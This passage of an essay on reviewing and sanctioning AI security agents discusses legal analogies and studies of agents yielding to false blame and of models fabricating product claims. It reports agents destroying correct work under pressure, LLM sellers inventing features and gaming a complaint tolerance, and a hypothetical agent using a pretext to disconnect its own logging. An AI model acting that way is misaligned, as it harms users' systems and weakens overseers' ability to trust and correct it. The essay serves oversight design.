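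Critics object that the rule also protects boards that deserve blame. Disney's president, Michael Ovitz, left in 1996 after 14 months and received severance worth about $130 million. A Delaware judge criticised how the directors had handled his contract but held none of them liable. The presumption can also protect a disloyal director who leaves no evidence of bad faith.

Qualified immunity protects American officials, including police officers, from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court defended this protection partly by arguing that fear of lawsuits would discourage officials from doing their duty. The Court also stopped considering whether the official had acted with malice, because courts could seldom settle disputes about motive without a trial.

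This makes cases easier to decide, but it lets an official escape liability for malicious conduct that earlier law had not clearly prohibited. In 2019 a federal appeals court granted immunity to officers in Fresno, California, whom two men accused of stealing more than $225,000 during a search. The court held that no clearly established law made such a theft a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and it did not decide whether the officers had taken the money.

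The protection may also be unnecessary for the purpose the Court gave. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied payments in police misconduct cases and found that governments paid 99.98% of the money. An officer who expects the city to pay has little reason to fear damages, although a lawsuit can still take up time and hurt the officer's reputation.

For AI agents, the business judgment rule is the better model because it leaves good faith open to question. A company could presume that the network agent was honest, for example when it disconnected the payroll server, unless the record gives a specific reason for doubt. Delaware courts drop the presumption when directors profit from a deal they approve, and a company should similarly drop it when a defensive action also reduced the agent's own supervision, as disconnecting the logging machine would.

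### How an AI agent could fall silent

An agent might keep quiet because it anticipates a penalty. Deterrence depends on the same foresight, so an agent that ignores the threat of punishment is also hard to silence with that threat.

Training could silence an agent even if the agent makes no such calculation. Suppose the company trains the next version of the agent on past verdicts, with a reward of 1 for an alarm that passes review, a penalty of 4 for one that a reviewer condemns, and nothing for silence. The average reward for an honest alarm is zero if reviewers wrongly condemn 20% of honest alarms. If they condemn 10%, the average is 0.5 and training encourages honest alarms. If they condemn 30%, the average is -0.5, and training makes alarms rarer even if every one was honest.

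The new version could fall silent without knowing that reviews exist. It would probably stop reporting ambiguous signs first, where reviewers who know the outcome make the most mistakes, while still reporting obvious attacks. An average across all alarms could hide the change. Every copy of the model would share the habit, which would last until somebody retrained the model, even if the penalties were abolished.

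Vendors can silence an agent too. A vendor that must pay whenever its agent's emergency request is proven to be a pretext, and that expects some of those findings to be wrong, might ship the agent with such requests switched off. The customer would then bear the cost of any intrusion. This may be the most likely kind of chilling at present, since companies do calculate such risks.

### Agents that gave in to false accusations

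There is little direct evidence on either of the routes through the agent itself. The closest experiments test how agents respond to unfair blame. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 365 tasks in which someone falsely blamed correct work for a later problem. The files contained good reasons to keep the work, but the agent couldn't access the system holding the facts that would have disproved the accusation.

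In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The records show that someone approved the certificate, but only its provider can confirm that it is working properly. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask the provider to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement but removed the certificate anyway, which took the secure site offline.

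Agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% with Claude Opus 5 and 60.1% with MiniMax M2.7. In more than half of the Opus 5 runs where this happened, the agent had already cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. Blame from someone in authority caused more harm than the other kinds of pressure, such as urgency. The rate also depended on the coding program used to run the model. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode.

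Mao and colleagues then tried three protections on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four programs. The evidence rule was an instruction to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The action gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the command again. The live-signal gate did the same, but only when the recent transcript showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or overlooking evidence.

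| Protection | Accepted at least some blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Action gate | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Live-signal gate | 18.5% | 10.8% |

All the accusations were false, so an agent that rejected every criticism would have done no harm. The figures therefore don't measure whether these protections would also make an agent resist blame it deserved. Another model judged whether the agents had accepted blame, and it agreed with human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked.

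The experiment is quite indirect evidence of chilling. The agents faced no sanction for standing firm, they weren't reporting threats, and they failed by acting rather than by keeping quiet. But it does show that a mistaken accusation can do harm even without a penalty. If a manager called the network agent's defence an overreaction at five past three, the agent might reconnect the payroll server while the intruder was still there.

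Qwen 3.5 9B accepted at least some false blame in 69% of runs. A reviewer who asks an agent whether it overreacted, and records its apology as an admission, may therefore be condemning an honest agent on worthless evidence.

### Allowing for an expected rate of complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a reputation penalty that judges can apply when they can't find out the truth. In the paper's simulated market, language models write product listings and often invent features to win sales. The market operator can't check the listings and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake.

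A penalty proportional to all complaints would hurt honest sellers, so the design ignores complaints up to a tolerance. Each round, a seller's rating falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

and otherwise slowly recovers. D is the complaint rate, τ the tolerance, r the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall strength of the penalty. The λ term makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often when misled. Mistaken complaints run at 5% in the basic setting, and the tolerance is half as much again, at 7.5%.

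Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under three established reputation systems, 91% under a flat penalty, and 89% under the same design without the tolerance. This result follows largely from how Yang and colleagues built the simulation, since honest sellers attract only mistaken complaints and the tolerance is set above the rate of such complaints. The comparison still shows what share of their sales honest sellers lost under the other penalties.

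A tolerance also allows some lying. A perfectly calculating seller could lie just enough to stay within it, misleading 2.3% of buyers in the basic setting. If mistaken complaints became four times as common, the tolerance would have to rise, and such a seller could mislead 12.5% of buyers. When the models were told to exploit the tolerance, they lied far too much to stay within it and lost their reputation.

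For the network agent, the design would forgive false alarms up to a margin above their usual rate. Six of the agent's last 40 alarms were false. If its true error rate is 15%, chance alone would produce more than six false alarms in 40 about 39% of the time. An allowance of nine would reduce the risk of an undeserved penalty to about 7%. But an agent that makes six honest mistakes could then add three invented alarms without penalty. The allowance should therefore cover only unexplained errors, and a proven pretext should count against the agent however good its record is.

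This evidence is also indirect, because the sellers were advertising products and the honest ones followed a fixed policy, so they couldn't become more timid. The study suggests that a penalty may affect models less than its designers expect. A fall in reputation alone had almost no effect on how much the models fabricated. They fabricated less when they were given a note after each fall with an instruction to reconsider what they had changed, and the reduction lasted when they kept that note in memory. In the two models that lied most, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points. If agents overlook consequences this easily, unannounced sanctions may neither deter agents from using pretexts nor silence honest ones.

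### Protecting honest alarms

Penalising deception instead of error removes most of the risk to an honest agent. If the company punished every false alarm, an agent with a 15% error rate would accept a sanction of at most 33. If reviewers mistook only one false alarm in ten for a lie, e would fall to 0.015 and this ceiling would rise to 333. But deception is harder to prove than error. If reviewers could prove only one pretext in fifty, the floor would rise to 500, above the ceiling, and the range would close again. Reducing an agent's authority after an honest mistake may also act as a sanction on an agent that values its authority, so the company should try better tools first.

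Requiring stronger proof for heavier sanctions is probably the most useful remedy. Kaplow shows that raising the sanction and the standard of proof together can keep deterrence constant while reducing the expected penalty for honest conduct. In the last row below, stricter proof halves the share of pretexts that reviewers catch but cuts wrongful findings by five-sixths:

| Review | Pretexts caught | Honest claims condemned | Sanction must exceed | Sanction must stay below |
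|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 10% | 20 | 50 |
| Biased | 50% | 30% | 20 | 17 |
| Biased, with stricter proof | 25% | 5% | 40 | 100 |

The figures are invented. The method works only if wrongful findings fall proportionally more than correct ones, so it would fail if the bias affected strong-looking evidence just as much. It can also make the company's statistics look worse. Suppose only ten honest agents dare to speak up under biased review, and reviewers condemn three. If stricter proof encourages 90 to speak up, reviewers will condemn four or five, even though each agent's risk falls from 30% to about 5%.

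The company can still act on weaker evidence when the consequences for the agent are mild. A mismatch between the agent's claim and its actions might justify granting it narrower capabilities next time, but withdrawing the model should require replays and other independent evidence.

Leniency for quick self-correction helps when the agent discovers its own mistake. Suppose it learns at ten past three that the foreign login came from an employee's phone. If it can reconnect the payroll server and report the error without penalty, the salaries go out on time at eight. But if reviewers treat a correction as an admission of guilt, the agent may do better to leave the server off and defend its decision at the nine o'clock review.

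An agent with a pretext could exploit leniency toward self-reported mistakes by disconnecting the logging machine for ten minutes, doing what it wanted, and then reporting the disconnection as a mistake. The leniency should therefore cover the disconnection but not what the agent did while the machine was off. Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that the agent should also have to cite new evidence before it abandons a defence, because otherwise giving in to pressure from a manager could look like self-correction.

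Reviewing failures to raise an alarm makes silence less safe. Suppose a sanction T follows when the company discovers that the agent ignored strong evidence of an intruder, which happens with probability d. An honest agent now speaks up if

B + dT > eS

Under biased review with S at 25, the expected loss from speaking up is 7.5. If the company discovers a quarter of the cases in which an agent stays silent about a threat, the agent will report the threat only if T exceeds 10.

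If T is too large, though, the agent will report every odd login, like the doctors who order unnecessary tests. The company should therefore penalise silence only when the evidence was strong, and hide the outcome from the reviewer to limit hindsight bias. The company can find cases by working back from known intrusions or by checking quiet nights at random. The right standard of proof may differ between these two methods, as Kaplow found in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* when he compared investigations of known harm with random audits.

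A company can also measure whether review discourages honest reports by staging intrusions on a test server. If the agent reports 95% of them before the company introduces sanctions and 70% afterward, the policy has probably discouraged it from reporting. The company can then tell a copy of the agent that nobody will review it, as in the earlier test for deterrence. If the copy goes back to reporting the intrusions, the agent was avoiding a penalty, and changing the policy may be enough. If the copy doesn't, training is the likelier cause, and the company will have to correct the verdicts it used to train the agent.
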